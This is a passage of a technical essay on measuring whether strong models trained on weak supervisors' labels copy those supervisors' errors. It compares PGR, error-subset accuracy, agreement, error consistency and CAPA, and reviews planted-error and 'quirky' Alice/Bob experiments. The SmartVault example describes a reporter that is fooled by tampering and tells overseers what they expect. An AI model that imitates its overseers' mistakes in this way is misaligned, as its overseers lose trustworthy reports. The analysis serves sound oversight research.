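If a lack of capacity were the main obstacle to copying, PGR for a given supervisor should fall as the student gets larger. It fell on chess puzzles, though a larger student also has a higher ceiling to reach. It rose on language tasks, which fits better with pretraining having made those tasks familiar. Burns and colleagues trained for only a few passes over limited data, so their curves don't show where PGR would have settled on either kind of task.

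## Accuracy on the examples the supervisor got wrong

An obvious alternative to PGR is *r*, the student's accuracy on only the examples the supervisor got wrong, since those are the examples where copying the supervisor can be detected. An exact imitator repeats every error, so its *r* is 0. If the ceiling is a fair measure of what the model knows, a direct translator's *r* should be close to *r\**, the ceiling's accuracy on the same examples. Dividing *r* by *r\** therefore gives 0 for the imitator and about 1 for the translator.

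### Students that score well by knowing nothing

When the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, the other answer must be right, so a student gets credit for every disagreement on these examples, whatever the reason. A student that flips a coin has an *r* of 0.5, and one that always contradicts its supervisor has an *r* of 1, which is higher than the *r* of most ceilings.

The rest of the test exposes both of them. Where the supervisor is right, the coin-flipper is correct half the time (*a* = 0.5) and the contradictor is never correct (*a* = 0). So *r* means little without *a*, and a simple way to combine them is

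$$
a+r-1
$$

Suppose a student contradicts its supervisor with the same probability *q* on every question. It keeps a share 1 − *q* of the supervisor's correct answers and corrects a share *q* of the errors, so *a* + *r* − 1 is 0 for any *q*. A student that always copies its supervisor (*q* = 0), one that picks answers by coin flip (*q* = 0.5) and one that always contradicts its supervisor (*q* = 1) all score 0. To score above 0, a student must contradict its supervisor more often when the supervisor is wrong than when it is right.

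This is only arithmetic, and weak-to-strong researchers have not adopted it as a standard measure. Statisticians use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to judge medical tests. Here the student's disagreement corresponds to a positive test result and the supervisor's error to the disease.

The next table adds these three students to the earlier example, in which students A, B and C all had a PGR of 0.27:

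| Model | *a* | *r* | *r*/*r\** | *a* + *r* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitator | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Contradictor | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| Student A | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Student B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Student C | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Both measures separate A from C, which PGR could not do. The sum is also closely related to PGR. If the supervisor is right on exactly half of the test, corrections and new errors carry equal weight, and PGR equals the student's *a* + *r* − 1 divided by the same quantity for the ceiling. If the test were reweighted so that supervisor errors made up half of it, PGR would be 0.24 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.69 for C.

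With more than two possible answers, a student can contradict a wrong supervisor and still be wrong. If there are *k* answers and the student picks at random among those its supervisor didn't choose, it corrects only one in *k* − 1 of the supervisor's errors. The sum that equals 0 for all three uninformed students becomes *a* + (*k* − 1)*r* − 1. A chess position often has about 30 legal moves, so a student guessing this way would correct only about 3% of its supervisor's errors. A high *r* is therefore much harder to get by luck on chess puzzles than on yes-or-no questions.

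### Pseudolabel correction

The closest idea in the theoretical literature is pseudolabel correction, in which a student ends up more accurate than its labels. As Lang and colleagues define it, this requires more than a positive *r*. If the teacher is wrong on a share α of the examples, the student improves on it only when

$$
\alpha\,r>(1-\alpha)(1-a)
$$

Their film-review experiment shows the difference. For each kind of review, they report how often the teacher's crude rule was wrong (α), how often the student was wrong (*e*) and how often the student disagreed with the rule (*d*). These three figures are enough to calculate *r* on a two-way task. Where the rule is right, a disagreement is the same thing as a mistake, so those cases cancel out of *d* − *e*. Where the rule is wrong, the student disagrees on a share α*r* and errs on a share α(1 − *r*). Solving for *r* gives

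$$
r=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{d-e}{\alpha}\right)
$$

| Reviews | Rule wrong | Student wrong | Student disagrees with rule | Implied *a* | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 12% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% | 0.77 | 0.41 |

Each of the student's published figures is the worst of five training runs, and different figures may come from different runs, so the last two columns are estimates. By these estimates, the student corrected about four in ten of the rule's mistakes on the positive reviews, but it also mislabelled nearly a quarter of the positive reviews that the rule had labelled correctly. From the error rates alone, the student would seem to have learned little on these reviews beyond the rule's mistakes.

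Lang and colleagues explain corrections by looking at an example's neighbours, which in this experiment are paraphrases of a review. A paraphrase can replace the word that misled the rule, so a wrongly labelled review may have many correctly labelled neighbours. A number *c* measures how well the two groups connect: any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled reviews that makes up a share *u* of them must have neighbours among more than a share *cu* of the wrongly labelled ones. (The theorem needs this only for certain groups, which depend on what the student can learn.) If the student gives a review and all its paraphrases the same answer, and fits the weak labels well enough, then

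$$
e\;\le\;d+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)
$$

Substituting the formula for *r* turns this into a guarantee for two-way tasks that *r* ≥ ¾*c*. Lang and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so *r* should be at least 0.64 and 0.37, respectively. The values implied by the error rates, 0.86 and 0.41, are both above these limits. This is encouraging but limited support, because it comes from one dataset and real students do not treat every paraphrase alike.

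*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces such connections to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern the weak model can use and one that only the strong model can use. In the simplified model described earlier, these are the pictures that show both a dog's face and its tail. If this is right, a student's *r* depends partly on how many overlap examples its training data include.

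In the film review example, *a* + *r* − 1 can also be positive for a student that ignores the text. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, three-quarters of the rule's mistakes are on positive ones. A student that called every review positive would therefore have an *r* of 0.75 and an *a* of 0.43, so *a* + *r* − 1 would be 0.18. Calculating *a* + *r* − 1 separately for each kind of review and averaging the results fixes this, because the student gets 1 on the positive reviews and −1 on the negative ones, for an average of 0.

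### How much of the student's error comes from copying?

A low *r* can mean that the student copied its supervisor or that the questions were too hard for it. This ambiguity led to an argument in the comments on *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk on the forum LessWrong. One character notes that neural networks can learn well from very noisy labels, and asks why biased human ratings should be so dangerous. A commenter answered with a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors.

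Another commenter, an optimist on this point, cited the OpenAI experiments as evidence that such errors are not obviously fatal, because stronger students kept improving on labels from the same weak supervisor. A sceptic replied with rough figures read from the graphs in which Burns and colleagues plot student-supervisor agreement on the language tasks. The sceptic took the supervisor to be right 60% of the time. The student agreed with it on about 90% of the questions it got right and, choosing a middling value, 70% of those it got wrong. For 100 questions, that gives:

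| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (60) | 54 | 6 |
| Supervisor wrong (40) | 12 | 28 |

The student is wrong on 34 questions. The sceptic blamed 6 of these errors on the student "just being dumb" and the other 28 on copying the supervisor's errors, and concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance. The optimist correctly pointed out that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but this doesn't establish how many of the 28 errors came from copying.

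A third commenter found the flaw in the sceptic's calculation, which blames all 28 errors on copying and so assumes that the student would otherwise have answered all 40 questions correctly. Some questions are harder than others, and the two models are similar in some ways, so they would make some of the same mistakes even if both had trained on correct labels. When student and supervisor are about the same size, training the student on correct labels would produce roughly another copy of the supervisor, so almost none of their shared errors could be blamed on the weak labels. The graphs of agreement don't include the model trained on correct labels, so they can't show how much the weak labels lowered the larger students' accuracy.

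The missing figure is *r\**. In the sceptic's example *r* is 0.3, and the number of errors due to weak supervision depends on how many of the same 40 questions the ceiling would miss:

| *r\** | Missed by ceiling | Missed by student | Extra misses under weak supervision | *r*/*r\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 28 | 8 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 28 | 20 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 0.30 |

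Blaming all 28 errors on copying is right only in the bottom row. The sceptic's broader conclusion, that copying was the main obstacle, could still hold at an *r\** of 0.8, where weak supervision would account for 20 of the student's 34 errors. But if the ceiling got only half of the 40 questions right, weak supervision would account for 8. An *r\** of about 0.5 is realistic, since it averaged 0.48 in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Those experiments used other models, though, so the same figure can't be assumed for the OpenAI graphs.

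*r\** has to come from the same examples as *r*, so the ceiling's overall accuracy is a poor substitute. In the same averages, the ceilings answered 86% of all questions correctly. A student with an *r* of 0.40 would have a ratio of 0.83 with the correct *r\** but only 0.46 with the overall figure. A student that had recovered most of the ceiling's accuracy on the examples the supervisor got wrong would then look like one that had copied the supervisor heavily.

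The 8 extra errors are a net figure, because the student and the ceiling may not miss the same questions. The student could miss as many as 20 questions that the ceiling gets right, and correctly answer 12 that the ceiling misses. To find the actual numbers, researchers would have to compare the two models question by question. They would also need a second ceiling, trained the same way with a different random seed, because even two copies trained on correct labels will disagree on some hard questions.

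### Random and systematic errors under one number

The third commenter, who was not optimistic, thought the best reason to doubt the OpenAI results was a set of experiments in which the supervisor's errors were easy to predict and the strong student learned many of them. Overall *r* may not show this, because it averages over predictable and unpredictable errors.

Take the reviewer of computer programs again, with 200 accidental errors and 100 overlooked bugs among 1,000 programs. The usual-answer imitator corrects only the accidental errors. A second student tries to judge the programs for itself but is unreliable on difficult ones, and corrects two-thirds of each group:

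| Student | *r* on accidental errors | *r* on the overlooked bug | Overall *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual-answer imitator | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Unreliable judge | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Only the second student would be useful for finding the overlooked bug. Adding *a* doesn't help, because the imitator keeps all the reviewer's correct answers, so its *a* + *r* − 1 is also 0.67. If the unreliable judge makes some new errors, the imitator scores higher.

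The LessWrong commenters also argued about a study in which networks trained on handwritten digits stayed accurate despite large amounts of label noise. The sceptic objected that the correct label had always been at least as common as any wrong one, and that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the two were equally common. The sceptic's explanation was that a network that must give a single answer gives the most common label. Suppose 20% of the images of a 1 are labelled 7. Such a network answers 1 every time, so its *r* on the mislabelled images is 1. If 60% are labelled 7, it answers 7 every time and its *r* is 0. The optimist replied that accuracy had started to fall well before the labels were equally common, which this explanation doesn't predict. The change from correcting an error to copying it may therefore be less abrupt in practice, but *r* still depends heavily on the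 kind of error.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting *r* separately for errors that a model can learn to predict. They could rank the errors by predictability using the check proposed earlier, in which another copy of the strong model learns to predict where the supervisor fails. If a student's *r* stayed close to *r\** even on the most predictable errors, it would be hard to argue that the student was imitating the supervisor's usual answers. Sorting the errors leaves fewer in each group, though, which makes *r* less precise. In a group of 25, an *r* near 0.5 has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

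### When the benchmark is wrong

This analysis assumes that the test's labels are correct. A few wrong labels have little effect on overall accuracy, but they can badly distort *r*. When the supervisor is right and the label is wrong, the question counts as a supervisor error, and a student that gives the same correct answer is marked wrong.

Suppose that 4% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong, independently of the supervisor's answers, and that the supervisor scores 90%. If its true accuracy is *p*, its score is 0.96*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*), so *p* must be about 93.5%. The supposed supervisor errors then come from two places:

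$$
\underbrace{0.065\times0.96}_{\text{supervisor wrong, label right}}\approx6.3\%
\qquad
\underbrace{0.935\times0.04}_{\text{supervisor right, label wrong}}\approx3.7\%
$$

A perfectly truthful student matches the labels only in the first group, so its *r* is 6.3/10, or about 63%. On the test as a whole it scores 96%. The distortion grows quickly as the supervisor improves, because there are fewer real errors to outnumber the faulty labels:

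| Supervisor's score | Share of "supervisor errors" that are label errors | *r* of a perfectly truthful student |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 17% | 83% |
| 90% | 37% | 63% |
| 95% | 79% | 21% |

With a supervisor that scores 95%, a student that was never wrong would look like one that copied most of its supervisor's mistakes.

Dividing by *r\** helps if the label errors are random, because a ceiling that had learned the truth would lose the same points as the truthful student, and the ratio would still be 1. If the errors follow a pattern, the ceiling can learn it from the labels. Dividing then doesn't help, because *r\** rises towards 1 while the truthful student stays at 63%. If the supervisor has learned the same pattern, it agrees with the benchmark on the wrong answer, so the question never enters the error subset and the truthful student loses the point from *a* instead.

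Experts can find most of the faulty labels that affect *r* by rechecking only the subset. For a supervisor that scores 90% on 1,000 questions, they would have to recheck 100 questions instead of all 1,000. They would remove about 37 false supervisor errors and miss only two or three real ones, where the supervisor's answer matched a wrong benchmark label.

### The answers that nobody has

Experts can recheck a benchmark only if they can tell which answers are right. On tasks that people cannot evaluate, nobody could identify the supervisor's errors, so nobody could calculate *r*. If people knew which of their own yes-or-no labels were wrong, they would reverse them, leaving no supervisor errors to measure *r* on.

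*Trust Functions* (2026) treats weak-to-strong training as a data selection problem whose key challenge is identifying the correct weak labels. It cites evidence that a model's internal representations can reflect whether an answer is correct even when the model's final output is wrong. A method based on such signals might well improve training, but it is much less suitable for calculating *r*, because *r* would only be as accurate as the method's guesses. In the extreme case, a researcher who counted a label as wrong whenever the student disagreed with it would get an *r* of 1 for any student that disagreed at all.

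More unlabelled data cannot replace correct labels either. Li and Cai prove this for their two situations with identical answers and opposite true values. Any procedure without correct labels will, in at least one of the two, be wrong at least half the time about whether the student beat its supervisor. They also show that a modest number of correct labels may be enough. For the linear models they study, the number needed to choose well between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on how many features the student uses. Someone still has to supply labels that cover the cases in question.

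Estimating *r* also takes more labels than estimating the accuracy gain. On a yes-or-no test, the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor depends only on the questions where they disagree. For student B, those are 125 of the 1,000 questions, with 90 corrections and 35 new errors. But *r* is the number of corrections divided by all the supervisor's errors, including the 210 that B copied, which are somewhere among the 875 questions where the two agree. Labelling the 125 disagreements and a random 300 of the agreements would typically place B's *r* between about 0.27 and 0.34.

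People could supply some of these labels on tasks slightly beyond their usual ability, for instance by giving experts a lot of time. They would find only the errors that people can detect with enough effort. Suppose a supervisor makes 300 errors, experts identify 200 of them, and the student corrects 180 of those. The student's *r* on the known errors is 0.90. Its *r* on all 300 could be anywhere from 0.60, if it copies every undetected error, to 0.93, if it corrects them all.

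## Agreement with the supervisor and shared mistakes

Student-supervisor agreement, *G*, is the share of test questions on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the correct answers, so they could measure it even on tasks that nobody can check. It also limits how much more accurate the student can be than the supervisor. If the two agree on 98% of the questions, the student can be at most 2 percentage points more accurate.

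### What agreement adds to accuracy

On a yes-or-no task, student and supervisor agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$
G=w\,a+(1-w)(1-r)
$$

Subtracting this from the earlier formula for the student's accuracy, now written *A*, removes *a*, and rearranging gives

$$
r=\frac12+\frac{A-G}{2(1-w)}
$$

So three overall figures, the two accuracies and the agreement, are enough to calculate *r*. The student's accuracy exceeds its agreement exactly when it is right on more than half of the supervisor's errors. Here are the invented students that all had a PGR of 0.27, with a supervisor that is right 70% of the time:

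| Model | Accuracy *A* | Agreement *G* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 75.5% | 94.5% | 0.18 |
| Student B | 75.5% | 87.5% | 0.30 |
| Student C | 75.5% | 59.5% | 0.77 |
| Strong ceiling | 90.5% | 72.5% | 0.80 |

### Larger students repeat fewer errors

Burns and colleagues measured how often the students agreed with their supervisor on the language tasks, the chess puzzles and reward modelling. With plain training, agreement was high for students of every size, and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. They take this as a sign that the students were imitating some of the supervisor's errors.

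A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means that the two share some mistakes. But models can share mistakes without copying. The ceiling in the table was not trained on the supervisor's labels, yet its agreement is 72.5%, above the supervisor's accuracy of 70%. The gap can be much wider in real experiments. In the averages from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the ceilings agreed with the supervisors on about 87% of the questions, although the supervisors answered 79% correctly. The ceilings and supervisors had trained on the same correctly labelled examples, which may have made their mistakes more alike.

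In the OpenAI experiments, agreement fell as students got larger on all three kinds of task. On the language tasks, it fell especially sharply where the supervisor was wrong, and the trend persisted when the team used cross-entropy instead of accuracy. The confidence loss lowered agreement further, mainly on the supervisor's errors. In a few settings where this loss worked best, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so on yes-or-no tasks those students must have corrected more than half of their supervisor's errors.

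The trend with size has two possible explanations. Larger students may be less inclined to imitate, or they may simply know more of the answers. Suppose a student gets a supervisor-error example right only if the ceiling does, and gives up a share *m* of those right answers in favour of the supervisor's. Then *r* = *r\**(1 − *m*), and the supervisor's errors that the student repeats include everything it never knew:

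| Student | *r\** | Right answers given up (*m*) | *r* | Supervisor errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 25% | 0.30 | 70% |
| Large, equally inclined to copy | 0.80 | 25% | 0.60 | 40% |
| Large, twice as inclined to copy | 0.80 | 50% | 0.40 | 60% |

Both large students repeat fewer errors than the small one, even though neither has a weaker tendency to copy. To choose between the explanations, researchers need *r\** for each size of student, which the forum estimate also lacked.

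If the student and the ceiling both keep nearly all of the supervisor's correct answers, PGR is close to *r*/*r\**, or 1 − *m*. The rise in PGR with student size on the language tasks therefore suggests that larger students used a larger share of their capability. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as students grew, even though agreement with the supervisor also fell. The larger students there probably agreed less because they were more capable, while using a smaller share of that capability.

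Smaller experiments also show that size doesn't reliably protect against copying. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-2-XL, the largest model in its family, overfitted to labels from the smallest, and attributes this to its greater capacity. In another test, a model with 70 million parameters supervised students with up to a billion. With more passes through the data, the students' predictions became closer to their supervisor's and less accurate.

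### The same wrong answer

On a yes-or-no question, a student that copies its supervisor's mistake and one that doesn't know any better give the same wrong answer. Chess can separate the two cases, because a position offers many wrong moves. Take 200 puzzles that the supervisor gets wrong:

| Model | Solved | Supervisor's wrong move | Another wrong move | Same move when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
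| Strong ceiling | 100 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Student that copies | 60 | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Student that knows less | 60 | 35 | 105 | 25% |

Both students have an *r* of 0.30. The last student shares wrong moves with the supervisor at the same rate as the ceiling, so nothing suggests that it learned them from the labels. The copying student played the supervisor's move in 90 of its 140 failures, compared with the 35 expected at the ceiling's rate.

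Burns and colleagues report only overall agreement for chess, which isn't enough for this comparison. If *q* is the share of supervisor errors that the student repeats exactly, then *A* − *G* = (1 − *w*)(*r* − *q*), which gives the difference between *r* and *q* but not either value. Someone with the individual answers to their 5,000 test puzzles could calculate both. The same comparison would be possible on many of the language tasks if researchers kept the original multiple-choice questions instead of converting them to yes-or-no questions.

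The ceiling is a much better baseline than random guessing, because language models often share wrong answers even when neither taught the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

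The mistakes of more accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and architectures. If this holds in weak-to-strong experiments, the ceiling model sets the baseline slightly too high for a less accurate student, so the comparison would understate how much the student copies its supervisor.

Some mistakes are common to almost everyone, such as a natural-looking blunder in chess. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this in a study of 38 models. For each pair, it uses the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would coincide. If applied to a student, this method would give more weight to mistakes that the student shares only with its supervisor. Even with this correction, pairs of models shared more wrong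 answers than expected by chance, so the student would still need to be compared with the ceiling.

### Correcting for chance

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency, which they developed to compare image classifiers with people. Let *c*<sub>obs</sub> be the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> the share expected if their errors were independent:

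$$
c_{\text{exp}}=wA+(1-w)(1-A)\qquad
\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}
$$

An exact copy scores 1, and two models with unrelated errors score 0. On a yes-or-no task *c*<sub>obs</sub> is simply *G*. For student B, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.7 × 0.755 + 0.3 × 0.245, or 0.602, so κ is (0.875 − 0.602)/0.398, or 0.69. The other models can be compared in the same way:

| Model | *c*<sub>obs</sub> | *c*<sub>exp</sub> | κ | Highest κ possible at this accuracy |
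|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.945 | 0.602 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Student B | 0.875 | 0.602 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Student C | 0.595 | 0.602 | −0.02 | 0.86 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.725 | 0.662 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The numerator of κ is 2*w*(1 − *w*)(*a* − *r*). Error consistency is therefore positive when the student does better on the questions its supervisor gets right than on those its supervisor gets wrong, and close to zero for student C, which does about equally well on both. A student that knew every answer and reported it would also score 0.

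The last column shows that differences in accuracy limit κ. A model that is right 90.5% of the time can't repeat many of the errors of a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, so its κ can't exceed 0.39. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) finds that differences in accuracy and a bias towards particular answers both strongly affect κ in practice. A fall in κ as students get larger could therefore come from their higher accuracy alone. Error consistency also doesn't account for which wrong answer each model gave, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out, so it wouldn't distinguish between the two chess students.

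Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers were more consistent with one another than people were. The networks had learned from the same kind of data, but not from one another's answers. The researchers regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. Two sorting programs, for example, can use different algorithms and always produce the same list.

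### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, extends error consistency in two ways. Its measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is

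$$
c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\times\text{average of }\frac{1}{k-1}
$$

where *p̄*<sub>1</sub> and *p̄*<sub>2</sub> are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and *k* is the number of options. The final step is the same as for κ.

An example from the paper has two yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 (correct answer: yes) | Question 2 (correct answer: no) |
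|---|---|---|
| Model 1's probability of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Model 2's probability of "yes" | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Both models are right on question 1 and wrong on question 2, so their error consistency is 1. CAPA uses the probability that the two models' answers match, which is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on question 1 and 0.56 on question 2, an average of 0.61. Each model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or about 0.21.

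This makes CAPA poor at detecting exact copying when models are unsure. A perfect copy of model 2 would score only 0.09 against the original, because two draws from the same uncertain probabilities often differ. Replacing each model's probabilities with its most probable answer avoids this, and on yes-or-no tasks CAPA then equals error consistency. On tasks with more options, this version of CAPA would still distinguish the chess student that copies from the one that knows less. But it treats all wrong options as equally likely, so unrelated models that tend to make the same common mistake will score above 0.

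### Similarity before training and the gain afterwards

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to predict which students would benefit most from weak labels. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and ran all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks using the confidence loss. They measured each student's similarity to its supervisor before training it on the weak labels, and compared its accuracy before and after training instead of using PGR. On average, the students started at 75.1%, below their supervisors' 79.2%, and finished at 82.5%.

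Students gained more on tasks where they started out less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the team controlled for the difference in starting accuracy between supervisor and student. Similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in gain, but only about 12% of the variation that remains after this adjustment.

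The 180 training runs amount to closer to 15 independent comparisons, because similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models. The team also dropped three weaker supervisors after some of their students lost accuracy, so the result may not extend to supervisors that know less than the student. Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation, which would require a way to make models less similar without harming their abilities.

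They explain this by complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor knows some things the strong model doesn't, and the student learns them from the labels. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling was wrong, the students were correct 42% of the time, compared with about 12% where both were wrong. The team attributes much of that 12% to chance, because training on a different random half of the correct labels changed about 11% of a model's answers. They conclude that a student could in principle beat the usual ceiling by combining everything the two models got right.

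The comparison with 12% probably overstates the supervisor's contribution. Questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are likely to be close calls, whose answers change most easily when a model is retrained. A second ceiling, trained on different correct labels, might also have got many of these questions right. Multiplying the published averages suggests that the students differed from the ceilings on only about 7% of all questions, less than the 11% that retraining alone can change.

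The students' behaviour on the training questions is better evidence that the labels had an effect. When only the supervisor was right, students gave its answer on 59% of training questions and 42% of new ones. When only the ceiling was right, they gave the supervisor's wrong answer on 44% of training questions and 28% of new ones. The students learned both knowledge and mistakes from the labels, and relied on them less on new questions.

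Overall agreement shows little of this. By the same averages, the students agreed with their supervisors on about 88% of the new questions, compared with 87% for the ceilings. The students had switched to the supervisor's answer on about 4% of the questions and away from it on about 3%, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

### From shared mistakes to the reporter

If a student repeats its supervisor's unusual wrong answers much more often than the ceiling does, that is good evidence that it learned them from the supervisor's labels. Agreement with the supervisor's correct answers is harder to interpret. The student may have gained complementary knowledge and now represent a fact it didn't before, in which case a direct translator would report that fact. It may also have learned only what the supervisor would say. The student gives the same correct answer either way, so its accuracy rises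 in both cases.

Low agreement can't rule out imitation in the cases that matter most. In the SmartVault example, one student judges poorly lit cases correctly but is fooled in the 1% of cases that involve tampering. Its agreement with the person is 71% and its error consistency is 0.05, compared with 70% and 0 for a student that is always right. A student that detected all tampering but got 1% of cases wrong because of poor lighting would have the same two figures as the student fooled by tampering.

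## Tests built so that the two reporters answer differently

Agreement couldn't show which student is fooled by tampering, because an error caused by tampering counts the same as one caused by poor lighting. Researchers who plant the errors themselves know what caused each one, so they can separately score the examples on which a direct translator and a supervisor imitator would give different answers.

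### Supervisors with equal accuracy and different errors

For each of several language datasets, Burns and colleagues took the correct labels and reversed enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate. They made five such artificial supervisors, reversing the labels of:

- random questions
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling was least confident
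- the questions that the ceiling got right with the most confidence

These five supervisors are equally accurate, but some test a student better than others. Suppose the labels are right on 70% of questions and the ceiling is always right. A direct translator then has a PGR of 1 with any of the supervisors. An imitator of the supervisor's usual answers has a PGR of 0 if the errors fall on the longest questions, because it can predict the errors from question length and reproduce them. If the errors are random, the imitator can't reproduce them, so it also has a PGR of 1 and the test can't distinguish the two reporters.

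The students' results varied widely with the kind of error. The team also tracked how often students agreed with the supervisor during training on three datasets. Students learned the errors much sooner when the longest questions had the wrong labels than when a real weak model supplied the labels, and with random errors they often kept improving throughout training. The team reports that the confidence loss can help even when errors are easy to copy.

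In the small experiment with science questions described earlier, the student had all of its supervisor's features and more, so it could copy the supervisor exactly. When the supervisor's labels had no random errors added, the student was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor considerably more often than the supervisor was right. When the team instead used equally accurate labels with random errors, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

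The confidence loss recovered little of the gap on average when the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, so it is still not a reliable defence against copying. One likely reason is that the loss reaches full weight only after the first fifth of training, when the student had probably already learned to repeat the verdict.

To reproduce reversed labels on long questions, a student has to work out the right answer and then give the opposite one. A person who gets lost in long questions would instead guess, and be right about half the time. Because a student that copied the reversed labels would have to keep using its knowledge of the task, that knowledge might be easier to recover than it would be after training on a confused person's labels.

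The choice of supervisor errors also affects how accurate the ceiling is on them. Suppose the ceiling is right on 90% of questions and the supervisor is wrong on 30%. If the supervisor's errors fall on the ceiling's least confident answers, and these include all the ceiling's mistakes, then *r\** is 0.67. If they fall on its most confident correct answers, *r\** is 1. A student with an *r* of 0.67 would match the ceiling in the first case, but in the second it would repeat a third of the supervisor's errors while the ceiling repeated none.

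### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, planted correct answers and systematic errors in the same model. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight pretrained models and 12 datasets. Bob's answers follow rules like these:

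| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Did this person write this book? | Yes, if the first name is right |
| Is this the correct sum? | Yes, if it is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains a word from a list of positive words |

The reporter in this experiment is a linear probe on the model's activations. The team trained probes on Alice's prompts to predict her answers, then applied them to Bob's prompts. The correct answer and the model's output are the same on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to track either. Because they differ on Bob's prompts, a probe that still gives the correct answer there is a direct translator, while one that predicts the model's output gives Bob's answer, like an imitator.

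The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. A probe scored only on examples where Alice and Bob disagree gets 1 if it tracks the truth, 0 if it tracks Bob's answers, and 0.5 if it produces random numbers.

Probes on the models' middle layers mostly tracked the truth. Probes on later layers were trained on the same labels but sometimes followed the model's output, so the choice of layer could decide which reporter the researchers got. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer without labels from Bob's prompts. They took the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the kind of prompts the probes were trained on.

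The team also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's. These probes didn't simply follow the model's output either. The models seem to have represented both the truth and what Bob would say, whichever name was in the prompt. This makes eliciting latent knowledge hard, because a reporter could be reading either one.

The best method was logistic regression on pairs of activations, one from the prompt with "yes" added as the answer and one with "no". It recovered 89% of the gap when the team trained it on Alice's prompts and tested it on Bob's. In a stricter test, it learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and faced the hardest quarter of Bob's. There it recovered 75%. The team calls this score performance gap recovered too, but it measures a different gap:

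| | Usual PGR | PGR for quirky models |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the score | A fine-tuned student | A probe on a model that stays fixed |
| Measure | Usually accuracy | AUROC |
| Training labels | The weak supervisor's, some of them wrong | Correct answers, from Alice's prompts |
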